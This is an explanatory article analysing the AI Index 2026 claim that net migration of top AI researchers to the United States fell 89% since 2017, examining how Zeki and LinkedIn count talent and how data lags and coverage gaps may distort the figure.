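# The Decline in AI Researchers Moving to the United States Reported by the AI Index 2026

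## What did the AI Index report about AI researchers and the United States?

The AI Index is an annual collection of statistics on artificial intelligence produced by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The ninth edition, published on 13 April 2026, included among its headline findings that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. It also reported that the share of LinkedIn members in the United Arab Emirates who count as AI talent had grown by 121% between 2019 and 2025, faster than in any other country. UAE officials publicized this finding in May.

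The numbers come from two companies that count different people in different ways, so they cannot show on their own that researchers are turning down California for Dubai.

### The report and its suppliers

The AI Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, another Stanford project. The first edition, in 2017, had about 60 pages, according to Ray Perrault, a computer scientist who co-chairs the Index's steering committee. He spoke at an event in Washington two days after the 2026 report's release, and Brookings' *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026) is the transcript. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) has more than 400 pages. University researchers make up most of the steering committee, which also has members from Anthropic, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

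HAI says the report's independence matters because organizations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data about AI. The report is independent more in how it chooses and presents data than in how it gathers them. The AI Index staff count some things themselves, including patents and scientific papers, but they rely on outside suppliers for much of the rest. The 2026 edition credits seven suppliers: Epoch AI, GitHub, Lightcast, LinkedIn, McKinsey, Quid and Zeki. The figures on where AI talent lives and moves come from LinkedIn and Zeki.

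Zeki Data, a London company, tracks the careers of people who produce new work in AI. According to the appendix that Stanford HAI published with the report, Zeki has identified 658,000 such people outside China, each of whom has contributed to research, data repositories or new models. People who only apply existing technology are excluded. Zeki assembles career histories from the open web and from data it buys. The data it gave the AI Index covers people in companies and universities in 21 countries from 2010 to 2025. The 89% figure describes this group, which the report's charts label "top AI authors and inventors".

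LinkedIn defines AI talent much more broadly, counting any member who lists at least two AI engineering skills or has ever held an AI job, such as data scientist or machine learning engineer. Members describe their own skills and don't need to have published or built anything new. The share of a country's LinkedIn members who meet this definition is called its AI talent concentration, which is 0.88% in the United States. The UAE's 121% is growth in this share.

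Zeki's data can leave out a data scientist at an insurance company whom LinkedIn counts but who has never written a paper, and it can include a professor with well-known papers who has no LinkedIn profile. Stanford HAI puts Zeki's data in the first chapter, *Research and Development* (2026), and LinkedIn's in the fourth, on the economy. *Research and Development* describes Zeki's data as "a narrower slice" of AI talent than the labor market figures in the fourth chapter. LinkedIn also supplies migration figures, but the 89% does not come from them.

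The UAE had the fastest growth in LinkedIn's talent concentration but the fewest top AI authors and inventors of Zeki's 21 countries, with 3,090 people. These results are compatible because LinkedIn's figure is the growth of a share in a large, loosely defined group, while Zeki's is the size of a small, strictly defined one.

### The wording of the finding

The finding appears twice in the report. In the first chapter Stanford HAI placed it ninth among ten highlights, in a passage that makes four claims:

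- Compared with 2017, 89% fewer AI researchers and developers are "moving to the United States".
- The decline "is accelerating", and the latest year by itself brought a fall of 80%.
- The United States still has more AI talent than "any other country".
- It is attracting new talent "at the lowest rate in over a decade".

In its opening summary, the AI Index 2026 contrasted the same percentages with investment figures. It reported that American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion, but that the United States' ability to attract global talent was declining.

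Two of the four claims need qualifications that are missing from the highlight. Zeki's data begin in 2010, so "over a decade" can mean at most fifteen years. "Any other country" means any of the other 20 countries in the data, which do not include China, the one country that might plausibly rival the United States.

The phrase "moving to the United States" poses a bigger problem. Most readers would take it to mean arrivals, but the chapter's discussion of mobility and its chart both use arrivals minus departures. These two quantities can change in very different ways, as a small invented example shows.

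### Stocks and flows

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers and only migration changes that number, so nobody graduates into the field or retires from it. The country's *stock* is the number of researchers there at a given time, here 1,000. The *gross inflow* is the number who move in during a period, and the *gross outflow* is the number who move out. The *net flow* is the gross inflow minus the gross outflow.

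In the first year 30 researchers arrive each month and 10 leave. In the second year 25 arrive each month and 20 leave.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross inflow per month | 30 | 25 | −17% |
| Gross outflow per month | 10 | 20 | +100% |
| Net flow per month | 20 | 5 | −75% |
| Stock at end of year | 1,240 | 1,300 | +5% |

A headline could accurately report that arrivals fell by 17%, that net migration fell by 75%, or that the country had more AI researchers than ever. Much of the fall in net migration came from people leaving, which the phrase "moving to" does not cover. The number of researchers in the country kept growing throughout, and would start to shrink only if more left than arrived.

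For the chapter's chart, Zeki smooths its mobility data with a *12-month rolling average*, the mean of the latest twelve monthly values, because people are often slow to update their profiles after changing jobs. In the example, monthly net flow is 20 until December of the first year and drops to 5 in January. The rolling average for that January is (11 × 20 + 5) ÷ 12, or 18.75. It falls to 12.5 by June and does not reach 5 until December. Smoothing removes the noise of single months but shows sudden changes late. Because the result is a monthly average, a value of 5 means five people a month, or sixty over the year.

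Zeki's stock figures for 2025 are much easier to interpret than its flow figures. The United States had 220,520 top AI authors and inventors, followed by India (50,460), Germany (48,520), the United Kingdom (34,370), Canada (31,450) and France (18,820). The American total exceeds that of the next seven countries combined and makes up about 42% of the total for all 21 countries. Switzerland and Singapore had more relative to population, each with about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States.

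These stocks cannot be used to compare the United States with China. At the Brookings event, Perrault said that one of the things he most wished the AI Index could measure was the size of each country's AI-competent workforce, meaning the people who develop new technology. He said the AI Index has pieces of this for various countries, but "no uniform way" of bringing them together, and very little for China. He suggested that publications might serve as a rough guide to the size of a research community. China would rank high by that measure, since Stanford HAI puts it first in both the volume of AI publications and citations to them. The American lead in Zeki's data is large and probably real among the countries covered, but it is unclear whether the United States leads the world.

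### How the authors and the press presented it

HAI publicized the finding on the day of release in its summary article, *Inside the AI Index*. In it, Lynch (2026) put the finding under the heading "America's Draw Fades" and wrote that the flow of experts into the country was "dramatically slowing". She called them "AI scholars", whereas the report calls them researchers and developers in one place and authors and inventors in another.

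At Brookings, the report's lead author, Sha Sajadieh, called the decline an indicator "definitely worth watching". If the automated transcript is right, she also misstated it. After giving the 89% figure, she said that "80% of that decline" had come in the last year. The published claim, which is more reliable, is that the number itself fell by 80% in the last year. If the 2017 level is set at 100, the latest level is 11. On the published wording, the level a year earlier was 55, so about half of the total drop came in the last year. On Sajadieh's wording, the level a year earlier was about 82, and 80% of the drop came in the last year.

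Other speakers accepted the number and discussed what it might mean. Elham Tabassi, who directs Brookings' AI initiative and sits on the AI Index steering committee, called it "a remarkable drop". Sanjay Patnaik, also of Brookings, thought that Washington probably did not understand it very well, and Russell Wald, HAI's executive director, agreed that it mattered for policy. David Wessel, a Brookings economics fellow, asked Perrault how big a threat the "scary chart" of people coming to the United States represented. Perrault replied that immigration had been good for American technology, that he and his co-chair Yolanda Gil were both immigrants, and that turning down brilliant people was "shooting ourselves in the foot". He assumed that the United States is turning such people down, which may be true but cannot be determined from a count of moves.

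The press mostly reported the finding in stories about competition with China. In *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, an article for Fortune, Rogelberg (2026) described the flow of experts as "slowing to a trickle" and suggested that China's momentum might be contributing. She noted that more researchers were still entering the United States than leaving, which readers could easily miss given the 89% drop. But she also wrote that the decline was "accelerating 80%" in the past year, which is different from an 80% decline. A decline that speeds up by 80% might go from 10% a year to 18%.

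Under the heading "The brain drain", the Indian news site ThePrint set the American figure beside India's net outflow, the largest in Zeki's data for 2025. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) listed an 89% drop in "AI talent migration to the US" along with China's leads in patents, publications and industrial robots. The talent figure fits poorly in that list because Zeki's 21 countries do not include China, so its data cannot show whether researchers who would once have moved to the United States are now working in China.

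## What does the 89% figure count, and how is it calculated?

The 89% figure most likely measures a fall in net flow (arrivals minus departures), although the headline's wording suggests a fall in arrivals. If so, the United States gained a net total of about 236 top AI authors and inventors a month in 2017 and 26 a month in 2025. Neither Stanford HAI nor Zeki states that the figure is net, but Zeki's method and a few numbers on Stanford HAI's chart suggest it is.

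### Who is on the list

The "top" people on Zeki's list vary in education and specialty. According to Stanford HAI, 42% of those in the United States had a PhD in 2025 and 34% had a master's degree. The most common specialties worldwide include healthcare and bioinformatics, computer vision, and software engineering. A hospital researcher who publishes a model for reading X-rays could qualify as easily as someone who trains chatbots at OpenAI.

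The list has also changed size. In February 2024 the company, as Zeki Research (2024), announced findings about 140,000 top AI scientists and engineers. Fourteen months later, Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) put the number at 800,000. Quinn, in *Is America Losing Its Edge In the Global Race for AI Talent?*, called them "the world's top 800,000 AI experts". The AI Index's count of 658,000 excludes China, which may explain some of the drop from 800,000.

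Zeki must have widened its definition of a leading AI scientist or found many people it had missed, because the world's supply did not grow almost sixfold in fourteen months. The change should not create false trends within the AI Index series, because Zeki appears to reconstruct every year since 2010 from the careers of the people on its current list. But comparing numbers from different Zeki releases is risky.

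The mobility data cover 21 countries:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea
- **Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates
- **Americas:** Brazil, Canada and the United States

Besides China, the data leave out Iran, Pakistan, Russia, Taiwan and Turkey. The 21 national totals for 2025 add up to about 523,500 people, about 134,500 fewer than the 658,000 on the list. Stanford HAI does not explain the difference. Some of the remaining people probably live in other countries, and others may have no usable location for 2025.

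The restriction to companies and universities seems to leave out government laboratories and nonprofits. According to Stanford HAI, Zeki also excludes "records that began prior to 2010". The appendix does not make clear whether a record is a person's whole career, in which case many senior researchers are missing, or a single job, in which case Zeki drops only the early part of their history.

### How a career history becomes a move

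Zeki gathers career histories only from sources that don't require a login. For each year, it assigns a person to the country of the job they held that year. If the country changes from one job to the next, Zeki counts the person as having moved.

If an engineer works in Bangalore until June 2021 and starts a job in Seattle in July, her move counts as one departure from India and one arrival in the United States. If she goes back to Bangalore in 2025, her return counts in the opposite direction, so her effect on American net flow over the whole period is zero. The method uses where people work, not their citizenship, so an American coming home from a job in London also counts as an arrival.

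The count of arrivals may miss people who first come to the United States as students. Zeki takes a person's country from their career timeline and records degrees in a separate education timeline. An Indian student who comes to Michigan for a doctorate and then joins Google in California might never count as an arrival, because her first job is already in the United States. Stanford HAI does not explain whether Zeki treats doctoral research as a job. This could make a large difference to the count, since graduate school is a common way into American AI research.

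When someone's latest job has no end date, or their history stops before 2025, Zeki treats their last known country as their current one. A researcher who has moved from Boston to Zurich without recording the move online is still counted as being in the United States.

Zeki then smooths the flows with the 12-month rolling average, so the value for 2025 covers twelve months. The chart credits "Zeki Data, 2025", so Zeki may have supplied the data before the year ended, and the twelve months may not be January to December. The average also cannot account for moves that nobody has posted yet.

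### Arrivals or net flow?

In the web version of the chapter, Stanford HAI placed the net-flow chart directly under the 89% claim. Stanford HAI's (2026) summary article, published on the day of release, has the same note about differently scaled axes under "America's Draw Fades", so it apparently used the same chart. Zeki's own chart of American mobility, from its 2025 press release, is titled "12-Month Rolling Average of Net Flows of Top AI Talent in the US".

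The only mobility values Stanford HAI gives in the chapter are also net. For the United States, it gives a peak of 324.6 in 2022 and a value of 26.0 in 2025. Fudan University likewise wrote in a summary of the AI Index that "net talent inflows" had dropped by about 89%.

This reading requires net flow to have been positive in 2017, because an 89% fall from a net loss could not end at a positive 26.0. It apparently was positive, since the vertical scale on the American chart starts at zero, while the scales for the other countries go well below it. Stanford HAI writes that the United States "has remained net positive since 2020", which seems to imply an earlier net loss, but "2020" may be a slip for 2010, the year the data begin.

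The headline could still refer to gross inflow. Zeki tracks arrivals and departures separately, so Stanford HAI had the figures to calculate it. Suppose 500 people a month arrived in 2017. An 89% fall would leave 55 a month in 2025, and since net flow was 26, there would be 29 departures a month. That is about 350 departures a year from a group of 220,520, or one person in 630. This seems very low for such a mobile profession, but it is consistent with the printed numbers.

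The 89% figure is therefore better read as a decline in net flow, but this is an inference. Stanford HAI offers the data behind its charts for download, so readers can check which series falls by 89% from 2017 and by 80% from 2024.

### People per month

Stanford HAI's chart gives no unit for net flow beyond "12-month rolling avg.", but the values are almost certainly people per month. If Zeki counts whole people each month and averages twelve months, every result must be a whole number divided by twelve. Rounded to two decimals, it can end in .00, .08, .17 or .25, for example, but not in .10 or .30. The 2025 values for all 21 countries fit this pattern. The American figure of 26.00 is 312 ÷ 12, the British 5.17 is 62 ÷ 12, and the Canadian −7.08 is −85 ÷ 12. Only twelve of the hundred possible two-digit endings fit, so it is practically impossible for all 21 values to do so by chance.

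The values are almost certainly people per month, so 26.0 means that the United States gained 312 people over twelve months. They cannot be in thousands of people, the unit Stanford HAI uses in its chart of stocks, because the peak would then be 324,600, more than all the top AI authors and inventors in the country.

That is only 0.14% of the American stock of 220,520. Even the 2022 peak, about 3,895 people a year, was less than 2% of the 2025 stock. At that rate, net migration would take ten years to add about 39,000 people, so a single weak year changes the size of the American research community very little, though a weak decade would change it much more.

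The same values suggest that Zeki counts only moves between the 21 countries. Over the latest twelve months, the countries that gained people gained 502 in all, and those that lost people lost 498. If Zeki counted only moves between these countries, the two totals should match, because each arrival in one country would be a departure from another. If it also counted moves from Beijing, Tehran or Taipei, they could match this closely only by coincidence. Stanford HAI does not state that the data have this restriction, and the difference of four people has no obvious explanation. If the restriction exists, the 89% covers only researchers who came from or left for the other 20 countries, and a Chinese scientist who moved from Beijing to California would not be included.

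### What the percentages imply

Stanford HAI gives the 2022 and 2025 values but not those for 2017 and 2024. If the headline percentages describe net flow, we can calculate the missing values from them. An 89% fall to 26.0 in 2025 implies a 2017 value of about 236 (26.0 ÷ 0.11), and an 80% fall from 2024 implies a 2024 value of 130 (26.0 ÷ 0.20).

| Year | Net flow per month | Net flow over 12 months | Where the value comes from |
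|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 236 | about 2,840 | Calculated from the 89% fall |
| 2022 (peak) | 324.6 | about 3,895 | Printed by Stanford HAI |
| 2024 | about 130 | about 1,560 | Calculated from the 80% fall |
| 2025 | 26.0 | 312 | Printed by Stanford HAI |

The calculated values are approximate because the percentages are rounded. Any 2017 value from about 226 to 248 would produce an 89% fall, and any 2024 value from about 127 to 133 would produce an 80% fall.

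Net flow fell by 92% from its 2022 peak. Between 2017 and 2025, monthly net flow fell by about 210 people, and about 104 of that, or half, came in the last year. The Next Web reported that "80% of that decline" had occurred in the last year, a mistake Sajadieh also appears to have made at Brookings. If that were true, net flow would have fallen by 87% within the year, not the published 80%. The error makes the decline look much more sudden than it was.

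Stanford HAI says the decline "is accelerating," which is true in percentage terms but barely true in numbers of people. Monthly net flow fell by about 195 people between the 2022 peak and 2024, or roughly 97 a year, and then by 104 in the most recent year. The percentage decline rose from about 37% a year to 80%, mostly because a similar loss came out of a much smaller number. In the same way, someone who spends $100 a month from savings of $500 spends 20% of the savings in the first month and 50% of what remains in the fourth.

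The 2024 value does not fit with Zeki's earlier work. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*, an article on Zeki's 2025 report, described the United States as having already reached the "break even" point, where as many top researchers were leaving as arriving. The AI Index percentages suggest that the net flow was still well above zero at that time. The two releases may cover different people or countries. Zeki may also have revised its recent figures upward as more people updated their profiles, in which case the 26.0 figure could rise too.

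### Why net flow exaggerates the fall in arrivals

In the earlier example of a country with 1,000 researchers, net flow fell much faster than arrivals. If departures stay the same, the relationship is simple:

percentage fall in net flow = percentage fall in arrivals × (arrivals ÷ net flow)

The arrivals and net flow on the right are the starting values. If 400 people arrive each month and 270 leave, net flow is 130 and the multiplier is 400 ÷ 130, or about 3. A 10% fall in arrivals then reduces net flow by 31%. Arrivals can't fall by more than 100%, because they can't go below zero, but net flow can if more people start to leave than arrive.

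Stanford HAI has not published the gross figures for the United States, so readers cannot tell how much of this happened. The invented cases below all start with 400 arrivals and 270 departures a month in 2024 and end with the net flow of 26 that Stanford HAI reports for 2025.

| What happens to departures | Arrivals in 2025 | Departures in 2025 | Fall in arrivals | Fall in net flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
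| They rise slightly | 300 | 274 | 25% | 80% |
| They stay the same | 296 | 270 | 26% | 80% |
| They fall by about 30% | 216 | 190 | 46% | 80% |
| They fall by 80% | 80 | 54 | 80% | 80% |

In the first case, arrivals in the United States fall by a quarter from the year before, but a reader who took the headline literally would think they had fallen by four fifths. In the last case, the headline is right about arrivals, because arrivals and departures fall by the same percentage and so net flow does too. The "80%" is therefore compatible with anything from a noticeable slowdown to a near halt in movement both ways.

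Small errors in the data are magnified in the same way. Suppose Zeki finds 300 arrivals and 274 departures but misses 5% of the arrivals. The true number of arrivals is then about 316, and the true net flow is 42 instead of 26. The fall from 130 would be 68% instead of 80%.

### Arrivals and departures are both falling

In the report's policy chapter, Stanford HAI used the same Zeki data to plot arrivals and departures as separate lines from 2016 to 2025. The chart shows the United States and India individually and groups the other countries into regions. It is a better guide to the headline's claim than the chart that accompanies the headline, but its values aren't printed and have to be read off the scale. The American scale runs to 600 people a month, far above the net-flow peak of 324.6, which suggests that many researchers were leaving the United States even when its net gain was largest.

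Stanford HAI says that "both inflows and outflows are declining". If this holds for the United States, the third row of the table is more accurate than the first two, and arrivals fell by more than the roughly 25% that a constant number of departures would imply. Net flow would then have dropped because arrivals fell by more than departures did, not because more researchers left the country.

A fall in both arrivals and departures is quite different from the usual idea of a brain drain. Stanford HAI interprets it as a sign that AI researchers increasingly stay within their own country or region instead of moving around the world. That would fit the data, but so would a large number of recent moves not yet recorded in researchers' profiles, since the missing moves would lower both counts.

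Much of the rise and fall in American net flow probably comes from changes in the number of researchers moving from India, rather than a change in how researchers everywhere regard the United States. Stanford HAI describes the two countries' lines in the net-flow chart as a near mirror image, because the United States has been the main destination for Indian AI talent. India is also the only other country in the chart with a scale in the hundreds, which runs to a loss of 350 people a month.

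### The choice of 2017

Stanford HAI does not say why it measures the decline from 2017. The data begin in 2010 and the chart of arrivals and departures begins in 2016, so neither start date explains the choice. It may have chosen 2017 because the first AI Index came out that year.

Net flow was about 37% higher at its 2022 peak than in 2017, then fell 92% in about three years. Fudan's summary wrongly calls 2017 "the peak". Measuring from 2017 makes the fall look slightly smaller, but it hides the earlier rise. A drop of 89% "since 2017" sounds like a steady eight-year decline, which would be about 24% a year.

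The United States gained a net 325 AI researchers a month in 2022, up from about 236 in 2017. A policy or trend that had kept researchers away since 2017 would also have to explain that increase. The decline began after the 2022 peak, and the 2017 figure is useful mainly as a sign that the peak was unusually high. A return to the 2017 level would explain only part of the decline, because net flow had fallen well below that level by 2024.

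## Could part of the fall come from the way the data are gathered?

Part of the 80% fall in the last year probably comes from moves that Zeki had not yet picked up when it supplied the data. The longer decline since 2022 is harder to explain this way. Researchers have had years to record the moves they made in 2023, and the decline appears in two sets of Zeki figures released about a year apart. Neither Zeki nor Stanford HAI has published an estimate of the errors, so readers can only infer their size.

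### Late profiles

Stanford HAI says people are especially slow to update their profiles after layoffs and career breaks, but it does not say how long the delay usually is.

The delay mainly affects the most recent figures. A researcher who moved in 2019 and updated her profile a year later was in the data by 2020, but one who moved in autumn 2025 may still be listed at his old job. The newest year in the series will therefore always show fewer moves than took place.

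The 12-month rolling average does not fix this. Suppose American net flow is really 130 people every month, but everyone who moves waits six months before updating their profile. Zeki would count 130 in each of the first six months of the latest year and zero in each of the last six, so the average would be 65. An analyst who saw the sudden drop to zero in the unsmoothed data would suspect that data were missing. The rolling average turns that drop into a steady slide, which looks much more like a real decline.

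If Zeki misses the same share of arrivals and departures, the correction is simple:

true net flow = recorded net flow ÷ share of moves recorded

The table applies this to the 2025 value of 26.0, assuming that the data for earlier years are complete. The values for 2024 (about 130) and 2017 (236) are those implied by the headline percentages.

| Share of 2025 moves recorded | True net flow per month | Fall from 2024 | Fall from 2017 |
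|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26 | 80% | 89% |
| 80% | 32.5 | 75% | 86% |
| 50% | 52 | 60% | 78% |
| 20% | 130 | 0% | 45% |

Late profiles could explain the whole fall in the last year only if Zeki were missing four out of five moves. If everyone waited equally long to update their profile, as in the example, that delay would have to be almost ten months. That seems too long to be typical, although some people never update their profiles. Even if late profiles did explain the whole fall in the last year, net flow would still be 45% below its 2017 level.

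Late profiles could exaggerate the decline, but they could also hide a net loss. Someone who loses a job in Seattle and goes home to Bangalore without another probably has less reason to update a profile than someone who moves to Seattle for a new job. If Zeki therefore misses more departures than arrivals, the true American net flow is lower than 26.0. Suppose it recorded all 300 arrivals a month but only 274 departures, missing a tenth of them. The true number of departures would be about 304, and the United States would be losing about four people a month.

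### The last known country

When Zeki has no newer information about where a person works, it carries forward their last known country. Stanford HAI defends this as a more reliable and less volatile way to count the active talent pool. That is reasonable for estimating how many people work in a country, but it is a problem for measuring moves between countries, because anyone who moves without their profile being updated counts as staying.

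If Zeki tracked 1,000 researchers but only 700 had current profiles, it might find that 14 of those 700 moved abroad this year, or 2%. If the other 300 moved at the same rate, six of them would also have gone abroad, but Zeki would still list them in their old countries. It would count 14 moves among 1,000 people, or 1.4%. Leaving out the 300 would give the right rate, but with a smaller group, the figures would vary more from year to year.

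The same rule inflates the count of researchers in any country that people leave without recording the move. This hardly matters for the American total of 220,520, since even 2,000 unrecorded departures would be less than 1% of it. But the reported net gain for 2025 was only 312 people, so a few hundred unrecorded departures would eliminate it.

### Researchers Zeki has not found yet

Zeki lists only people who have already produced new work in AI. An engineer who moved from Bangalore to Pittsburgh in 2025 might publish her first AI paper in 2027. Zeki could add her only then, so its figures would omit her 2025 move until 2027. Researchers who moved in 2017 have had eight years to produce work that would get them listed. This delay makes recent moves look rarer than older ones, even if people update their profiles promptly.

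The effect could be large because most of the 140,000 scientists and engineers in Zeki's 2024 report were early in their careers, according to the trade site HRTech Cube. The effect may also reduce recorded arrivals more than recorded departures, if newcomers to the field are more likely to move to the United States than to leave it.

Students who stay in the United States for a first job may never count as arrivals in Zeki's data. This would lower the count every year, but it would create a false decline only if a growing share of researchers came as students. Zeki's data would then show arrivals falling even if as many researchers as before were moving to the country.

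The researchers in the data may also be getting older as a group. If Zeki's exclusion of pre-2010 records removes everyone whose career began before 2010, then nobody in the data had been working for more than about seven years in 2017, but some had been working for fifteen by 2025. People often move abroad for a first job or a postdoctoral position and then settle down. The rate of movement could therefore fall as the group aged, even if each new generation moved as much as the previous one had at the same stage.

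### Moves to and from China

Neither Zeki nor Stanford HAI explains how the data handle moves between China and the United States. Zeki's 2025 report covered 115 countries but also left out China, according to Tech.co. The AI Index values suggest that Zeki counts only moves among the 21 countries.

If so, an engineer who moves from Beijing to California may be added to the American total without counting as an arrival, and she does not count as a departure if she later goes back. If she stops updating her profile, Zeki might still list her in California.

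Leaving out this flow could exaggerate or hide the American decline, depending on how the flow has changed. The cases below start with an invented net gain of 50 people a month from China in 2017, added to the 236 from the other countries.

| Net flow from China in 2025 | Total net flow in 2017 | Total net flow in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still +50 | 286 | 76 | −73% |
| Down to 0 | 286 | 26 | −91% |
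| Down to −50 | 286 | −24 | A gain becomes a loss |

The available evidence suggests that fewer Chinese researchers are coming. A Carnegie Endowment study of Chinese-origin AI researchers (2025) found that the United States was still good at keeping those already there, but limited data suggested that a larger share of talented researchers were staying in China from the start. Carnegie's later study *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), which includes China, is consistent with this. It put the share of top AI researchers working in China at 27.1% in 2022 and 40.6% in 2025, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

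Researchers who never leave China would not appear in a count of moves even if Zeki covered the country. Semafor's *Reports* (2025), a short news item, cited a Hoover Institution paper that found that more than half of the researchers named on papers from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had never left China to study or work. If such researchers would once have gone to California, the United States has lost arrivals that Zeki's data would not have included. Leaving out China therefore probably makes the American decline look smaller than it was, while late profiles make it look larger.

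### Telling missing moves from a real slowdown

Stanford HAI interprets the fall in both arrivals and departures as a real slowdown, but it could also come from researchers updating their profiles late. Each unrecorded move removes a departure from one country's count and an arrival from another's. If a third of all movers update late, recorded arrivals and departures fall by about a third everywhere and every country's net flow shrinks toward zero, just as would happen if a third of them had decided not to move.

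Most of the 2025 net flows are close to zero, as they would be if the data missed the same share of arrivals and departures. Apart from the United States and India, every country has a net flow between −7.1 and +5.2 people a month, on a chart whose scale runs from −40 to +40. But missing the same share of both can only make a gain smaller, and Canada went from a strong net gain around 2020 to a net loss of 7.1 people a month in 2025. That reversal must have another cause, either a change in the real movement of researchers or a change in the balance of who updates their profile.

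Zeki has the data for a better test, because it also tracks moves between academia, industry and government. If researchers also appeared to stop moving from American universities to American companies in 2025, late profiles would be a likely cause. If those moves stayed steady while international moves fell sharply, the slowdown in migration would be easier to believe. The test would not be conclusive, because a hiring slump could reduce both kinds of move. The AI Index's mobility charts can't be used for this test because they show only moves between countries and regions.

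Some outside evidence suggests a real slowdown. The consulting firm BCG found that international moves by highly skilled people fell by 8.5%, or about 220,000 people, from the previous year in its data through August 2025. But if American arrivals and departures had both fallen by 8.5%, net flow would also have fallen by 8.5%, far less than 80%. BCG also covers a much wider group of people than Zeki does. Its data may have the same weakness, because *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* takes at least some of its figures from LinkedIn profiles, which people also update late.

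### Comparing Zeki's editions

A more direct test is to compare Zeki's earlier and later figures for the same period. A decline caused by moves missing from the earlier figures should shrink as those moves are added, while a real decline should remain. Zeki published its *State of AI Talent Report 2025* in April 2025, about a year before the AI Index.

| | Zeki's 2025 report | AI Index 2026 |
|---|---|---|
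| People on Zeki's list | About 800,000 | 658,000 |
| Countries covered | 115 | 21 |
| People in the United States | 322,000 | 220,520 |
| Start of the American decline | Late 2022 | After a peak in 2022 |
| Latest American net flow | About zero | 26.0 a month |

The decline begins in the same year in both editions. Tech.co dated it to late 2022 from the chart in Zeki's 2025 report, and net flow in the AI Index also peaks in 2022. If late profile updates had created the downturn, its start should have moved to a later date as people filled in their moves from 2023. It did not, which is the best evidence in Zeki's data that the decline is real.

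They also roughly agree on the number of people moving. Citing the 2025 edition, Quinn reported that more than 10,000 Indians among the top AI talent had moved to the United States in five years, or about 170 a month. This fits an AI Index chart that shows India's net losses in the hundreds.

Zeki's 2025 report described net flow as break-even, which is harder to reconcile with the roughly 130 people a month that the AI Index percentages imply for 2024. If both were right about the same people, net flow would have risen to 26.0 after the 2025 report, and the latest change would be a small recovery.

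Timing is unlikely to explain the gap. A rolling average of 130 people a month means a net gain of 1,560 over twelve months. Zeki's report came out on 30 April 2025, so its data could include at most four months of that year. For the average to fall to zero in four months, net flow in each month would have to be about 390 people lower than in the month it replaced, a net loss of around 260 people a month. Net flow would then have to recover almost immediately.

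The difference in which countries are covered does not easily explain it either. For that to work, the United States would have to have been losing about 130 people a month to the countries that appear only in the 2025 report. But the AI Index data leave out countries such as Iran, Pakistan and Turkey, and most people would expect researchers from there to add to the American gain.

A change in the list of people tracked is a more promising explanation. The number listed in the United States fell by almost a third between the editions, from 322,000 to 220,520. Emigration cannot have caused this, because neither edition shows more people leaving than arriving. Zeki must have tightened its definition or removed people for some other reason, and those who remain may have moved between countries more or less often than those removed.

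The other likely explanation is that Zeki later revised its data. Over the following year, it may have added moves to the months that looked like break-even in April 2025, as people updated their profiles and it found new researchers. Zeki would have to have missed a larger share of arrivals than of departures at first, because missing the same share of both would shrink a net gain but not remove it.

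The published figures cannot distinguish between these two explanations. Zeki does not appear to have released a 2026 edition of its report or an account of how its past figures have changed. If the next AI Index uses the same source and definitions, a revised 2025 value still close to 26 would mean that the collapse was real, while one close to 100 would mean that most of the last year's fall came from delays in the data.

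### Zeki's predictions and its business

Zeki makes money from the subject it measures, so news that talent is moving is good advertising for it. Tom Hurd, a former head of intelligence analysis in the British government, founded the company with Margaux Bergen in 2021. According to Zeki Research, it advises governments, companies and foundations on how top talent moves and how to keep it. In its 2025 press release, Zeki Data also advertised "frontier alpha signals", which are meant to predict how innovative people, companies and countries will be. Another product, AI Moneyball, compares 2,000 leading AI researchers with 30,000 others to identify what the leaders have in common.

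Zeki Data wrote its 2025 release to make an impression. It called competition for AI talent "a zero-sum game" and made ten predictions. The first was that the United States would no longer be the "destination of choice" for top AI talent in 2025, and the second was that India would become a consumer of such talent instead of a provider. Semafor repeated the claim about India without testing it.

Zeki's own net flow data for the AI Index contradict both predictions. The United States had the largest net gain of the 21 countries in 2025, about five times that of the United Kingdom in second place, and India had the largest net loss. Zeki could argue otherwise, because "destination of choice" is vague. But if Zeki had adjusted its data to suit its forecasts, the numbers would have supported them better. Its commercial interest probably affects how it describes its findings more than the counts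 themselves.

The size of Zeki's list doesn't correct for errors that affect everyone in the same direction. If people update their profiles late, a list of 800,000 will be as out of date as one of 8,000. A large sample does reduce random error, and Tech.co thought this one strengthened the findings because similar studies usually have fewer people.

Published criticism of the 89% figure on any of these grounds is hard to find, so Zeki and Stanford HAI have had little to answer. The report warns about late profiles in its appendix, while Lynch told readers of the summary that the decline was "accelerating". The acceleration is the part of the headline finding that late profiles could most easily create, because the share of missing moves grows toward the end of the series.

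## Do other measures show the same decline?

No other published measure shows a fall as steep as Zeki's. LinkedIn's migration figure for the United States, which appears in the same AI Index, barely changed between 2024 and 2025. A study of authors at a leading AI conference shows the US share of the world's researchers falling since 2022, but that share can fall while the number of researchers in the country rises.

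### LinkedIn's migration figures

LinkedIn counts a move when a member changes the location on their profile, for example from Paris to London. For each country it takes the members who qualify as AI talent, subtracts those who left from those who arrived, and divides the result by the country's whole membership. Stanford HAI describes the method in its appendix. As a formula, it is:

net AI talent migration = (arrivals − departures) ÷ LinkedIn members at the end of the year × 10,000

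Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows a net gain of 1.22 AI workers per 10,000 members for the United States in 2025. The country ranked eighth, behind Luxembourg (5.23), the UAE (4.40) and five others.

The American figure for 2024 was 1.07, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). LinkedIn's measure therefore rose by 14% in the year when Zeki's net flow apparently fell by 80%.

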